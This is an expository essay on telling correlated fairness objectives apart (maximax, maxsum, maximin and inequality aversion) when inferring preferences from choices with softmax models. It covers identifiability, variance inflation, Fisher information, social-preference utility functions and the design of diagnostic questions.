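# Telling correlated objectives apart when learning human preferences from choices

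## Choices, candidate objectives and what it means to tell them apart

People's choices are a common source of evidence about what they want. Economists studying shoppers, psychologists running fairness experiments and engineers training chatbots on users' ratings all infer a rule that would produce the choices they observe. But several rules often lead to the same choice. Someone who gives money to the poorer of two strangers may want to help whoever has least, or may want the two to end up with equal amounts.

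In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020), participants played a hotel manager who chooses one drink to serve to two guests and knows how much each guest would enjoy each drink. In one question, the four drinks had utilities of (3, 4), (5, 8), (4, 11) and (12, 2), where each pair gives the two guests' enjoyment as numbers. The guests are the *recipients*, the people who receive a utility or payoff from the manager's choice, and the four drinks form the *choice set*.

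A *candidate objective* is a rule for scoring options that might explain a person's choices. Gates and colleagues considered four:

- *Maximax* prefers the option with the highest utility for any one recipient.
- *Maxsum* prefers the option with the highest total utility. Economists often call this efficiency.
- *Maximin* prefers the option in which the worst-off recipient has the most.
- *Inequality aversion* prefers the option in which recipients' utilities differ least, by a stated measure. The measure here is the product of the two guests' shares of the total, which reaches 0.25 when the shares are equal and falls towards zero as one guest's share approaches the whole.

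| Drink | Guests' utilities | Maximum | Sum | Minimum | Equality (product of shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | **0.245** |
| Second | 5, 8 | 8 | 13 | **5** | 0.237 |
| Third | 4, 11 | 11 | **15** | 4 | 0.196 |
| Fourth | 12, 2 | **12** | 14 | 2 | 0.122 |

Each drink is best on exactly one objective, so this choice is about as informative as a single question can be. But the top two equality scores are nearly tied, so a manager who cares only about equality and is a little careless will sometimes serve the second drink, which is the maximin choice.

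The phrase "by a stated measure" in the last definition matters because measures of inequality can disagree. Gates and colleagues describe inequality aversion in words as reducing the difference between the guests' utilities, but their formula depends on the difference relative to the total. Between (1, 2) and (8, 10), the first pair has the smaller difference, but the second has the more equal shares. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) lists several more measures, including the relative range (the gap between highest and lowest, divided by the mean) and the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality up to 1. Both rank options in the same order as the product of shares when there are two recipients, but they may rank them differently when there are three or more, so "inequality aversion" can then refer to several different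 objectives.

In a smaller choice set, (6, 6) against (4, 10), the first option has the higher minimum and the more equal shares, while the second has the higher maximum and the higher sum. Either choice by the manager fits two of the four objectives and counts against the other two. Such overlap is typical. Gates and colleagues say that in most of their questions the same drink was best on more than one objective. In *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, Ueshima and Kameda (2021) asked students to divide money among three strangers. In all 48 questions, one option had the larger total, while the other had both the higher minimum and the lower inequality. They remark that people often conflate concern for the minimum with concern about inequality, which is easy to do when the same option is better on both.

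### The softmax choice model

Inferring objectives from choices requires a model of how objectives lead to choices. The model has to allow for inconsistency, because people do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. The usual model gives each candidate objective a *weight*, a number that expresses its influence on choices. An option's score is the sum of its values on the objectives, each multiplied by that objective's weight. People are more likely to choose options with higher scores, and another number, the *scale*, sets how consistently they choose the higher-scoring option. Many papers call the scale the inverse temperature.

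In symbols, write $F_q(k)$ for the value of option $k$ on objective $q$, $w_q$ for the weight on that objective and $\beta$ for the scale. The probability of choosing option $k$ from the choice set $C$ is

$$P(k \mid C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_q w_q F_q(k)\right)}{\sum_{j \in C} \exp\left(\beta \sum_q w_q F_q(j)\right)}$$

This is the *softmax choice model*, in which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its weighted score. Economists call it the multinomial logit. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces it to an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, roughly that the odds between two options stay the same when other options join the set. He also derives it by assuming that a person's liking for each option is its score plus a random disturbance, and that the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and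 follow one particular bell-like distribution, the softmax probabilities result. In this derivation, a small scale means large disturbances.

Suppose a manager choosing among the four drinks puts all the weight on maximin. Dividing each drink's minimum by the largest minimum in the set, as Gates and colleagues did with every objective, gives the drinks values of 0.6, 1, 0.8 and 0.4. With a scale of 0, each drink has a 25 per cent chance of being served. The second drink's chance rises to only 33 per cent with a scale of 1, but reaches about 87 per cent with a scale of 10 and approaches 100 per cent as the scale grows without limit. Managers with these different scales all have the same objective but differ in how reliably they act on it.

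The formula's probabilities depend only on the differences between the options' scores. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that adding the same amount to every option's score does not change the probabilities. So if every drink in a set had the same sum, the weight on maxsum would not affect the choice among them, and no number of answers to that question would provide information about that weight.

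The other property is that the weights and the scale enter only as a product, so doubling every weight and halving the scale leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore fix one or the other by convention. Lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit* set the scale to 1, with the warning that a quantity may exist even if the data cannot determine it. Gates and colleagues used no separate scale and required the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Other researchers estimate a scale for each person. *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* includes simulations that separately vary the scale and a weight on other people's interest. The weight mainly changed how often the simulated people chose altruistically, and the scale mainly changed how variable their choices were.

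### Predicting, attributing and judging

Suppose a manager chooses between (6, 6) and (4, 10) many times and takes (6, 6) on 73 per cent of occasions. One analyst, with the scale set to 1, puts a weight of 3 on maximin and nothing on the other objectives. A second analyst puts a weight of 5.44 on inequality aversion and nothing on the others. Both models predict 73 per cent, so choices between these two options could not favour one analyst over the other. The weights differ because the options differ by a third on the rescaled minimum but by only about 0.18 on rescaled equality.

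Then the menu changes to (5, 5) against (6, 12). The second option gives both guests more, but less equally. The two models made identical predictions before, but now they differ on which option the manager will usually choose. The maximin model predicts that the manager will choose (5, 5) about 38 per cent of the time, and the inequality-aversion model predicts 65 per cent.

*Prediction* means getting the choice probabilities right over some range of questions. *Attribution* is the claim that one objective, rather than a rival, accounts for the choices. The standard methods aim at prediction. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe the usual procedure as fitting a model whose choices match the person's responses as closely as possible, and both analysts above did this. Testing the model on choices it has not seen is good practice,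 but it still tests only prediction. Gates and colleagues ran such a test, did much better than chance, and took the result as support for their inferred weights. The result supports the weights only as predictors of choices on similar questions. If two objectives mostly favour the same drinks throughout a pool of questions, testing on a held-out half of the pool does little to tell them apart.

For some purposes prediction is enough. A hotel that will only ever stock drinks like those in the pool does not need to know why its manager chooses as he does. Attribution matters when someone applies the inferred objective to options that nobody asked about, which is common because people usually learn an objective in order to use it elsewhere. Ueshima and Kameda point out that a government can reduce inequality merely by taking wealth from the rich, which does not in itself help the worst-off.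 In the drink example, this amounts to replacing (6, 12) with (6, 6). The change is an improvement under inequality aversion, makes no difference under maximin because the minimum is still 6, and is worse under maxsum because the total falls by six. An adviser who had seen people choose (6, 6) over (4, 10) and attributed the choice to a dislike of inequality might recommend the change to them even if they cared only about the guest with the least.

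A large weight on maximin means only that, given the model and the rival objectives in it, the person's choices followed the minimum. The person may never have thought in those terms. Flanigan and Si build their model on the idea that one person can hold several priorities at once, each with real authority. They also hold that some conflicts between these priorities have no settled resolution, such as the choice between saving one's mother and saving a thousand strangers. The softmax model always turns such a conflict into a score, so it can assign the same probabilities to a person who is torn and a person who barely cares.

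Fitted weights can't establish whether an objective is *right*. John Rawls argued for giving priority to the worst-off, while John Harsanyi defended something close to maxsum. On equality, Chen and Hooker report philosophical views ranging from an irreducible duty to pursue it to the view that inequality is unfair only when it lowers the total. If everyone in an experiment chose by maximin, that would be a striking fact about those people, and some philosophers would give it weight as evidence of considered moral judgement. Concluding that a manager or a machine ought to follow the same rule would still require an argument for why people's choices should settle the matter.

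### Identifiable and weakly identified weights

Weights are *identifiable* when no other weights imply the same choice probabilities for the options offered. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) frames identifiability as whether infinite, exhaustive data from a model would be enough to recover the model's parameters. If it would not, collecting more of the same data cannot determine the weights.

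The two analysts were in exactly that position. Keep the scale at 1 and leave only maximin and inequality aversion in play. Endless answers to the question (6, 6) against (4, 10) reveal one number, the probability of choosing (6, 6), and a probability of 73 per cent corresponds to a difference in scores of 1. The weights then have to satisfy

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\, w_{\text{maximin}} + \tfrac{9}{49}\, w_{\text{equality}} = 1$$

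which is one equation in two unknowns. The pair (3, 0) solves it, and so does (0, 5.44), along with every point on the line between them. The question (5, 5) against (6, 12) supplies a second equation, in which the maximin weight enters with a minus sign. The two lines cross at one point, and the weights become identifiable. The person has not changed, and neither has the model. The analyst has asked a different question.

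So identifiability depends on both the model and the questions asked. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies a choice model in which a person's random likings for different options can be correlated, and proves that no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal those correlations. To recover them, it asks people to choose the best of three options. These correlations are between options, not between objectives. Some priorities concern a whole decision rule, such as not letting harm fall disproportionately on one group. Flanigan and Si find that case-by-case comparisons reveal nothing about the most strongly global of these priorities.

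Data can also determine an option's total score without determining its components. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers people who compare whole sequences of events, where each step has a reward and a sequence is worth the sum of its rewards. Under the softmax model, if people observe everything that happens, the full set of comparisons determines what each sequence is worth, up to a constant, but not necessarily the reward for each step. The sums are enough to choose the best course of action in that same setting, as with the hotel whose stock never changes. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes the general point that different reward functions can produce identical softmax behaviour in sequential decisions.

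*Weakly identified* weights are unique in principle, but determining them takes far more data than is available. Suppose the second question had been (7, 7) against (5, 11). Together with the first question, it would still identify the weights. But the maximin analyst predicts that the manager will take (7, 7) 70 per cent of the time, and the inequality-aversion analyst predicts 68 per cent. Even if both analysts knew the answer to the first question exactly, the manager would have to answer the second about 2,200 times before the standard error of the observed share fell to half the gap between the predictions. By comparison, each participant in the drink study answered 20 questions.

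Objectives are also hard to tell apart when people choose erratically. When the scale is close to zero, every set of weights predicts nearly a coin toss, and the differences between the predictions are too small to detect reliably amid the noise. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, a study of how people learn from wins and losses, found that its model's parameters could be recovered well from simulated data except when the scale was very low. Those parameters were learning rates and the scale itself, rather than weights on fairness objectives, but the same reasoning applies to the weights.

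In practice, weak identification is more likely to mislead than a complete lack of identification. When weights are not identifiable at all, fitting software may fail or issue a warning. When they are weakly identified, it will usually return a single best-fitting set, and with 20 answers a few careless choices can decide whether maximin or equality gets the larger weight.

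## How candidate objectives come to overlap

Some candidate objectives overlap because of arithmetic, and no amount of data can separate them. Others overlap only because the available options tend to be good or bad on both objectives at once. These can be separated with better questions, or sometimes just with more answers.

### Two recipients

Take any option with two recipients and call the difference between their utilities the *gap*. The sum is the maximum plus the minimum, and the gap is the maximum minus the minimum. Subtracting or adding these two equations gives

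$$2\min = \text{sum} - \text{gap}, \qquad 2\max = \text{sum} + \text{gap}$$

In the hotel example, the second drink has utilities of 5 and 8, so their sum is 13 and their gap is 3. Subtracting the gap from the sum and halving the result gives 5, the drink's minimum utility.

Suppose inequality aversion means disliking the gap between guests. One manager puts a weight of 1 on maximin (helping the worst-off guest). Another puts ½ on maxsum (a high total) and ½ on keeping the gap small. These are two descriptions of the same rule, so both managers give every drink the same score and choose with the same probabilities in any possible question.

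The problem goes beyond maximin. If it does not matter which guest is which, an option with two recipients consists of only two numbers, its maximum and its minimum. A manager with weights on maximax, maxsum, maximin and a small gap gives an option the score

$$(w_{\text{maximax}} + w_{\text{maxsum}} - w_{\text{gap}})\max + (w_{\text{maximin}} + w_{\text{maxsum}} + w_{\text{gap}})\min$$

Choices can reveal the two brackets but not the four weights that make them up.

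Three of the objectives in the drink study, maximax, maxsum and maximin, overlap in this way. Gates and colleagues could still estimate separate weights because they divided each objective by its best value in the choice set. In the four-drink question, the best maximum is 12, the best minimum is 5 and the best sum is 15, so 15 times the rescaled sum equals 12 times the rescaled maximum plus 5 times the rescaled minimum. A question with different best values gives a different equation, so no single shift of weight among the objectives leaves the predictions for both questions unchanged. Estimating separate weights therefore depends on assuming that people judge each drink relative to the best one available. This may be true, but with raw utilities and a free scale, no number of answers could distinguish maxsum from an equal mixture of maximax and maximin.

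One result from Gates and colleagues may show this overlap. In one condition, participants imagined being one of the two guests without knowing which. When Gates and colleagues fitted weights to each participant and averaged them, maximin and maximax stood out. When they fitted a single set of weights to everyone's choices together, maximin received a weight of 0.52, maxsum 0.48 and maximax zero. They attribute the discrepancy to the high correlation between maximax and maxsum. A more specific explanation, based on the arithmetic, may be that a group in which some people follow the maximum and others follow the minimum will look rather like a group of people who follow the sum.

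### A third and a fourth recipient

With a third recipient, the maxsum and gap objectives no longer determine the maximin objective, because the sum includes a middle utility that affects neither the maximum nor the minimum. For example, (2, 6, 10) and (3, 4, 11) both have a sum of 18 and a gap of 8 between the highest and lowest utilities, so a manager who cares only about the sum and the gap is indifferent between them. A maximin manager prefers the second option, because its worst-off recipient gets 3 instead of 2. With two recipients, any options with the same sum and gap also have the same minimum.

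The second option also has the higher maximum. The gap is the maximum minus the minimum, so two options with the same gap but different minimums must also have different maximums. If maximax is among the candidates, a dislike of the gap is still an exact combination of two others, maximin minus maximax.

An analyst might hope to escape by measuring inequality across every pair of recipients, as the Gini coefficient does. With three recipients this makes less difference than it seems. Label the utilities low, middle and high. The three pairwise gaps are

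$$(\text{high} - \text{middle}) + (\text{middle} - \text{low}) + (\text{high} - \text{low}) = 2(\text{high} - \text{low})$$

and the middle recipient has dropped out. The Gini coefficient divides the pairwise gaps by a multiple of the total, so with three recipients it equals two-thirds of the gap between highest and lowest, divided by the total. The middle recipient affects it only by changing the total.

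When four recipients get amounts $x_1$ to $x_4$, from lowest to highest, the sum of the pairwise gaps is $3(x_4 - x_1) + (x_3 - x_2)$, so the gap between the two middle amounts now counts. The options (2, 5, 5, 8) and (2, 3, 7, 8) have the same maximum, minimum and total, but their pairwise gaps add up to 18 for the first and 22 for the second. Someone who consistently chooses the first must be responding to something other than maximax, maxsum or maximin. At least four recipients are needed to separate the weights on those three objectives and on the sum of pairwise gaps.

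Adding recipients makes it possible to separate the objectives but doesn't guarantee it. *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) opens with a choice between giving three people 9, 8 and 4 and giving each of them 8. The equal option has the higher total, the higher minimum and no inequality, so choosing it fits all three motives, even though no equation links them.

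### Measures of equality that are not linear

The equality measure in the drink study, the product of the two guests' shares, can be rewritten in terms of the gap:

$$\text{product of shares} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[1 - \left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{sum}}\right)^2\right]$$

This measure includes a ratio and a square, so no fixed weighting of it and the sum equals the minimum in every option. Maximin is therefore no longer exactly equivalent to a mixture of the other two objectives.

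Questions designed to remove the influence of one objective can still leave others overlapping. When every option divides the same total between two people, the option with the higher minimum always has the more equal shares. Maximin and equality therefore both rank (6, 6) first, followed by (5, 7), (4, 8) and (3, 9). Gates and colleagues held the total constant in four of their 20 questions to remove the influence of maxsum, but in those four, maximin and equality rank the drinks identically and maximax ranks them in reverse.

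An analyst can still try to separate maximin from equality in such a question by using a softmax model, because the sizes of the steps differ. The minimum falls by one each time, while the product of the guests' utilities, which measures equality, falls slowly and then faster, from 36 to 35, then 32, then 27. A person who follows equality should therefore find it harder to choose between (6, 6) and (5, 7) than between (4, 8) and (3, 9), while a person who follows the minimum should find both choices equally hard. Telling these people apart takes many answers and a formula for equality with exactly the right curve. If people dislike inequality but judge it by a slightly different measure, the analyst may mistake the difference in curvature for concern about the minimum.

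### When the chooser is also a recipient

In many experiments the person choosing also receives a payoff, so self-interest joins the list of possible objectives. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for these cases in 1999. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, a review of the field, give it in a form equivalent to

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

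Here $x_i$ is the chooser's own payoff and $n$ is the number of people, including the chooser. $\alpha$ measures how much the chooser dislikes being behind others, and $\beta$ measures how much they dislike being ahead. Dividing by $n-1$ turns each sum into an average over the other people. If the chooser gets 8 while two others get 12 and 5, the average shortfall is 2 and the average lead is 1.5. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the utility is 8 − 1.6 − 0.45, or 5.95.

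The inequality-aversion function does not directly include a concern for the total payoff, and several researchers have tried to improve it by adding one. Engelmann (2012) objects in *How not to extend models of inequality aversion* that these additions are equivalent to a much simpler change that needs no extra parameter, unless the data combine games with different numbers of players.

The algebra is short. Write $D$ for the sum of the chooser's shortfalls and $A$ for the sum of the leads. Each other person's payoff equals the chooser's own payoff, plus any shortfall, minus any lead. Adding up over everybody, the total payoff is $n x_i + D - A$. Now add $\gamma$ times this total to the Fehr-Schmidt function:

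$$(1 + n\gamma)\,x_i - \left(\frac{\alpha}{n-1} - \gamma\right)D - \left(\frac{\beta}{n-1} + \gamma\right)A$$

Dividing by $1 + n\gamma$ restores a weight of 1 on the chooser's own payoff and leaves an ordinary Fehr-Schmidt function with new parameters:

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha - (n-1)\gamma}{1 + n\gamma}, \qquad \beta' = \frac{\beta + (n-1)\gamma}{1 + n\gamma}$$

With three people, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the new parameters are about 0.46 and 0.38. A person who cares about the total makes the same choices as one who doesn't, but who dislikes being behind less and being ahead more. The division changes only the scale of a softmax model, so the choice probabilities also match once the scale is 1.3 times as large.

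Fehr and Charness report a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, covering 297 estimates from 41 articles, in which $\alpha$ averages 0.53 and $\beta$ averages 0.33. For two-person choices, those averages fit someone who cares about inequality but not the total just as well as someone who also puts a weight $\gamma$ of 0.2 on the total, with an $\alpha$ of 0.95 and a $\beta$ of 0.26.

Groups of different sizes do break the equivalence, because $n$ appears in the formulas. The person with $\gamma = 0.1$ in the example looks like someone with $\alpha = 0.58$ and $\beta = 0.33$ in a two-person game, but $\alpha = -0.05$ and $\beta = 0.60$ in a group of ten. An analyst who assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are stable could use this change to detect concern for the total. Engelmann replies that the extended function then yields implausible predictions. One reason is that, in the formula, the inequality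 terms are averages over the group but the total grows with every new member, so in a large enough group the chooser's own payoff hardly matters.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a rival function in 2002, which builds in concern for the total and for the worst-off person from the start:

$$U_i = (1-\lambda)\,x_i + \lambda\left[\delta \min(x_1, \dots, x_n) + (1-\delta)\sum_j x_j\right]$$

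The parameter $\lambda$ is the weight on everyone's welfare as against the chooser's own payoff, and $\delta$ divides that weight between the minimum and the total. On its face this is a different theory of motivation. With two people, however, it has the same form as the Fehr-Schmidt function. Fehr and Charness write both as a weighted average of the chooser's payoff and the other person's, with one weight on the other person for when the chooser is behind and another for when the chooser is ahead. For Charness and Rabin's function these weights are

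$$\text{behind: } \frac{\lambda(1-\delta)}{1 + \lambda(1-\delta)}, \qquad \text{ahead: } \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda(1-\delta)}$$

In the Fehr-Schmidt function, the weight on the other player's payoff is $-\alpha$ when the chooser is behind and $\beta$ when the chooser is ahead. A person with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.6$ therefore also has $\alpha = -0.17$ and $\beta = 0.42$. This person would rather get 7 while the other player gets 4 than get 8 while the other gets 2. One analyst could report a concern for the worse-off player and the total, and another could report guilt about being ahead. As long as the person stays ahead, all their choices will fit both reports.

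The theories differ in the value that a person who is behind places on the other's payoff. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\alpha$ is not negative, so this value is never positive, whereas Charness and Rabin's function implies that it is never negative. Choices made by people who are behind can therefore rule out one of the theories as originally stated, but not a version of it without the restriction on its parameters.

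With three or more people, the two functions are no longer interchangeable. Both can still represent a concern for the chooser's own payoff and for the total payoff, as Engelmann's result shows for Fehr and Schmidt's function. The remaining influence in Fehr and Schmidt's function is the difference between the chooser's payoff and each other person's, while in the other function it is the lowest payoff in the group.

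Engelmann and Strobel fitted a softmax model to choices in three-person groups. They wanted separate weights on total payoff, minimum payoff, the chooser's own payoff and two inequality terms, being behind and being ahead. They could not estimate all five separately because an exact equation links the total, own payoff and the two inequality terms. They therefore dropped own payoff in one fit, and in the other kept it and merged the inequality terms into one. Both fits also included a term for how far the chooser's share was from one-third. They reported odds ratios, the exponentials of the weights, so a value of 1 means no influence.

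| Term | Odds ratio without own payoff | Odds ratio with merged inequality terms |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.232 | 1.109 |
| Minimum | 1.492 | 1.492 |
| Own payoff | – | 1.373 |
| Avoiding being behind | 1.245 | – |
| Avoiding being ahead | 0.816 | – |
| Avoiding both equally | – | 1.007 |
| Share close to one-third | 0.953 | 0.953 |

The two fits are the same model, though Engelmann and Strobel describe the second as giving qualitatively the same results. Substituting the equation that links the terms converts the second column into the first, to within rounding, and the choice probabilities are identical. Yet the weight on the total, which is the logarithm of its odds ratio, is twice as large in the first column as in the second. How much these people care about the total is therefore undefined until someone decides which other terms to hold constant. The weight on the minimum does not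 have this problem, because the minimum does not appear in the equation.

### Overlap as a matter of degree

Most overlap is partial. In the four-drink question, the correlation is 0.94 between the maximum and the sum, and 0.68 between the minimum and the product of shares. A correlation of 1 would mean that one objective rises in strict proportion to the other across the drinks.

The *variance inflation factor* expresses what a correlation costs. Estimating the weight on one objective requires variation in that objective that the other does not share. When two objectives have a correlation of $r$, a fraction $r^2$ of the variation in one is predictable from the other, and only the remaining $1 - r^2$ helps to estimate its separate weight. In an ordinary regression, the variance of the estimated weight is therefore larger, by a factor of

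$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

than it would be if the objectives were uncorrelated. At 0.94 the factor is about 8, so an analyst needs eight times as many answers for the same precision. At 0.68 it is about 1.8, and at 0.49 it is 1.3. The cost rises slowly at first and then steeply, so a correlation of 0.5 is a nuisance, whereas one of 0.99 multiplies the required answers by 50.

With more than two objectives, $r^2$ becomes the share of one objective's variation that all the others together can predict, and pairwise correlations may no longer reveal an overlap. In the four-drink question, the minimum is exactly the sum minus the maximum, so its inflation factor is infinite in a model with all three, even though its correlation is only 0.18 with the sum and −0.18 with the maximum.

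### Only differences within a choice set count

The inflation factor comes from ordinary regression, where each observation has one value of each predictor, but in a choice the person compares several options and picks one. For the softmax model, the *Fisher information* is the appropriate measure of how much the answers can reveal about the weights.

Let $\theta_q$ be the product of the scale and the weight on objective $q$, and let $F(k)$ be the list of option $k$'s values on all the objectives. For each choice set $C$, let $\bar F_C$ be the average of these lists over the options, with each option counting in proportion to its probability of being chosen. The information in a series of questions is the matrix

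$$I(\theta) = \sum_C \sum_{k \in C} P(k \mid C)\,\bigl(F(k) - \bar F_C\bigr)\bigl(F(k) - \bar F_C\bigr)^{\top}$$

If the person chooses option $k$, a small increase in $\theta_q$ changes the log-probability of that choice in proportion to $F_q(k)$ minus the average of $F_q$ in the set. A choice therefore gives more information about an objective when the options differ more from their set's average on it. The matrix contains the expected squares and products of these differences. With many answers, its inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights.

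For two objectives, inverting the matrix gives a variance for the first weight of

$$\frac{1}{I_{11}\,(1 - \rho^2)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{I_{12}}{\sqrt{I_{11} I_{22}}}$$

which is the inflation factor again, with $\rho$ in place of $r$. The new correlation uses only differences between options within the same set, and it gives more weight to options that the person is likely to choose.

Because of that weighting, how informative a question is can depend on who answers it. For a manager who chooses drinks at random, the correlation between the minimum and equality in the four-drink question is 0.68. For the maximin manager with a scale of 10, who serves the second drink about 87 per cent of the time, it is 0.76. The information about the minimum, $I_{11}$, is also about a seventh as large, because most of this manager's answers are predictable. To reach the same standard error on the minimum's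 weight, the maximin manager would need to answer about nine times as many questions like this one, although the weight is also larger and so easier to distinguish from zero.

Subtracting each set's average has another consequence. Researchers often check for overlap by listing every option from every question and computing one correlation across the whole list. That pooled correlation mixes differences between options in the same question with differences between questions, and nobody chooses between options in different questions. Suppose a manager faces two questions:

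| Question | Utilities | Minimum | Product of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 4 | 2 | 0.222 |
| First | 3, 3 | 3 | 0.250 |
| Second | 4, 16 | 4 | 0.160 |
| Second | 5, 15 | 5 | 0.188 |

In each question, the option with the higher minimum is also the more equal one. Moving from the worse option to the better one raises the minimum by 1 in both questions and raises the product of shares by 0.0278 in the first and 0.0275 in the second, so the two objectives rise in almost exactly the same proportion each time. For a manager who chooses nearly at random, the variance inflation factor calculated from the Fisher information is about 40,000. Across all four options, however, the two objectives have a correlation of −0.64, which taken alone would imply that they tend to conflict and that their overlap inflates the variance by a factor of only 1.7. The negative correlation comes entirely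 from the second question, where the utilities are larger and less equal.

Pooling options across questions can also hide a conflict between objectives. If one question is a choice between (2, 4) and (1, 7) and another is a choice between (10, 12) and (9, 15), the minimum and the sum have a pooled correlation of 0.97, because both are higher in the second question. But within each question, the option with the higher minimum has the lower sum.

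The inflation factor is the same for correlations of −0.97 and 0.97 because it uses the square of the correlation. The sign still matters for working out which objective a person is following, at least when the analyst can assume that nobody wants a lower minimum or a lower total. Someone who repeatedly picks (2, 4) over (1, 7) must be giving the minimum some weight, because (1, 7) has the higher total. If they repeatedly pick an option that is better on both, they might be following either objective.

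Gates and colleagues pooled the drinks from all 20 of their questions and published the correlations between objectives. Maximax correlated positively with maxsum, and maximin with equality, while objectives from different pairs tended to correlate negatively. These correlations describe the pooled drinks accurately enough, but they do not show how well the 20 choices can separate the objectives. Dividing by the best value in each set reduces the differences between questions but does not remove them.

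Even a correlation of within-question differences can understate how much two objectives overlap. Ueshima and Kameda calculated, for each of their 48 questions, how far apart the two options were on the minimum and on the Gini coefficient. The two lists of differences had a correlation of 0.49, which gives an inflation factor of 1.3. This figure is a reasonable guide to the overlap in their analysis of mouse movements, because the model for that analysis has a separate term for the cursor's average position, but it probably understates the overlap in the choices themselves.

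The correlation between the differences understates how much the two objectives overlap, because one option was better on both measures in every question. A correlation measures whether the differences rise above and fall below their averages together, and it ignores the averages themselves. A softmax model of a choice between two options has no separate term to absorb those averages unless the analyst adds one. The order of subtraction is also arbitrary. If the analyst subtracted the left-hand option's scores from the right-hand option's, with the sides assigned at random, both differences would be positive in about half the questions and both negative in the rest. If the average difference on each measure were twice its standard deviation, for instance, this would raise the correlation from 0.49 to 0.90, and the variance inflation factor would be about 5.

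Ueshima and Kameda also used one model to estimate each participant's concern for the minimum relative to the total, and another to estimate concern about variance relative to the total. They found a correlation of 0.91 between the two estimates across 36 participants, and call it unsurprising. A participant who usually picked the option with the smaller total would score high on both. The correlation is therefore not evidence that people who care about the worst-off also tend to dislike inequality.

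### Why the minimum and equality move together elsewhere

The same overlap occurs outside experiments. Ueshima and Kameda say that the minimum and the variance of people's resources are often correlated in everyday settings. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose two recipients' utilities are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. The minimum then has a correlation of −0.5 with the gap between them, since a low minimum leaves more room for a large gap. With three recipients, the correlation between the minimum and the gap from lowest to highest is −0.58, and it approaches −0.71 as the number of recipients grows. Adding recipients breaks the exact equations between objectives but strengthens this correlation.

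Dividing a fixed amount strengthens the connection further. When two people split a sum of money, giving more to the one with less both raises the minimum and narrows the gap. In a larger group, a transfer from the richest person to the poorest does both unless it is so large that they change places. Many real decisions about fairness are like this, including how to divide an inheritance or whether to fund a benefit from a tax on high earners.

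Growth has a different effect, which depends on how inequality is measured. If (4, 8) becomes (8, 16), the minimum doubles, the shares stay the same and the gap widens from 4 to 8. *Consolidating behavioural economics and rational choice theory* (2021) notes that relative measures of global inequality have been falling while absolute measures, which depend on differences in income, have been rising. So inequality can appear to fall or rise while the poorest gain. Someone who welcomes such a change might care about the minimum or about relative inequality, but does not seem to be guided mainly by absolute gaps.

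People also tend to discard options that are worse in every respect before deliberating. Each remaining option must have some advantage, so a higher total usually means a lower minimum or less equality. Gates and colleagues deliberately did something similar by excluding any drink that another drink in the set beat on all four objectives. This probably helps explain why maximax and maxsum conflicted with maximin and equality in their questions, even though the sum and the minimum of two independent utilities normally rise together. Such screening increases the conflict between the total and the minimum but does little to separate the minimum from equality, because an option that does well on one usually still does well on the other.

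An experimenter can break these patterns by constructing unusual options, but this means asking about choices that people seldom face. Ueshima and Kameda argue that keeping a moderate correlation may help in understanding ordinary decisions, but concede that it may have distorted their estimates. At one stage of the mouse movements, a larger difference in inequality appeared to draw participants towards the less equal option, and Ueshima and Kameda suspect that the correlation between the two measures caused this.

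## Designing choices that separate the objectives

A *diagnostic choice* is a question that a person would answer differently depending on which of two candidate objectives they held. To build a set of these questions, an analyst lists the candidate objectives, looks for pairs of options that the objectives rank differently, and checks that at least one question separates each objective from each of the others. The analyst then varies the order of the options and repeats the questions, because people make mistakes.

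### A three-question design

Three questions can separate the four objectives in the hotel example. The table shows which option each objective favours.

| Question | Maximax | Maxsum | Maximin | Inequality aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) or (4, 10) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
| (4, 4) or (5, 9) | (5, 9) | (5, 9) | (5, 9) | (4, 4) |
| (12, 2) or (9, 8) | (12, 2) | (9, 8) | (9, 8) | (9, 8) |

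The choice between (6, 6) and (4, 10) sorts the objectives into only two groups. The choice between (4, 4) and (5, 9) separates maximin from inequality aversion, because (5, 9) gives both guests more, but less equally. The choice between (12, 2) and (9, 8) separates maximax from maxsum. Leaving out any one of the three choices would make two columns of the table identical.

With two recipients, separating all four objectives takes at least three two-option questions, even though two answers can combine in four ways. Inequality aversion favours the option with the more equal shares. If that option also has the higher total, its worse-off recipient gets a larger share of a larger amount, so maxsum and maximin favour it too, and only maximax can favour the alternative. If it has the lower total, the alternative gives its better-off recipient a larger share of a larger amount, so maximax and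 maxsum both favour the alternative, and only maximin can go either way. Ties aside, the objectives therefore have a fixed order, from maximax through maxsum and maximin to inequality aversion. Each question can split this order at only one point, and separating all four objectives requires splitting it at three.

A single question with four options can separate all four objectives, as the four-drink question did. No two-option question can set maximin against the other three objectives at once, so distinguishing it from them with such questions takes at least two answers, such as choosing (6, 6) over (4, 10) and (5, 9) over (4, 4).

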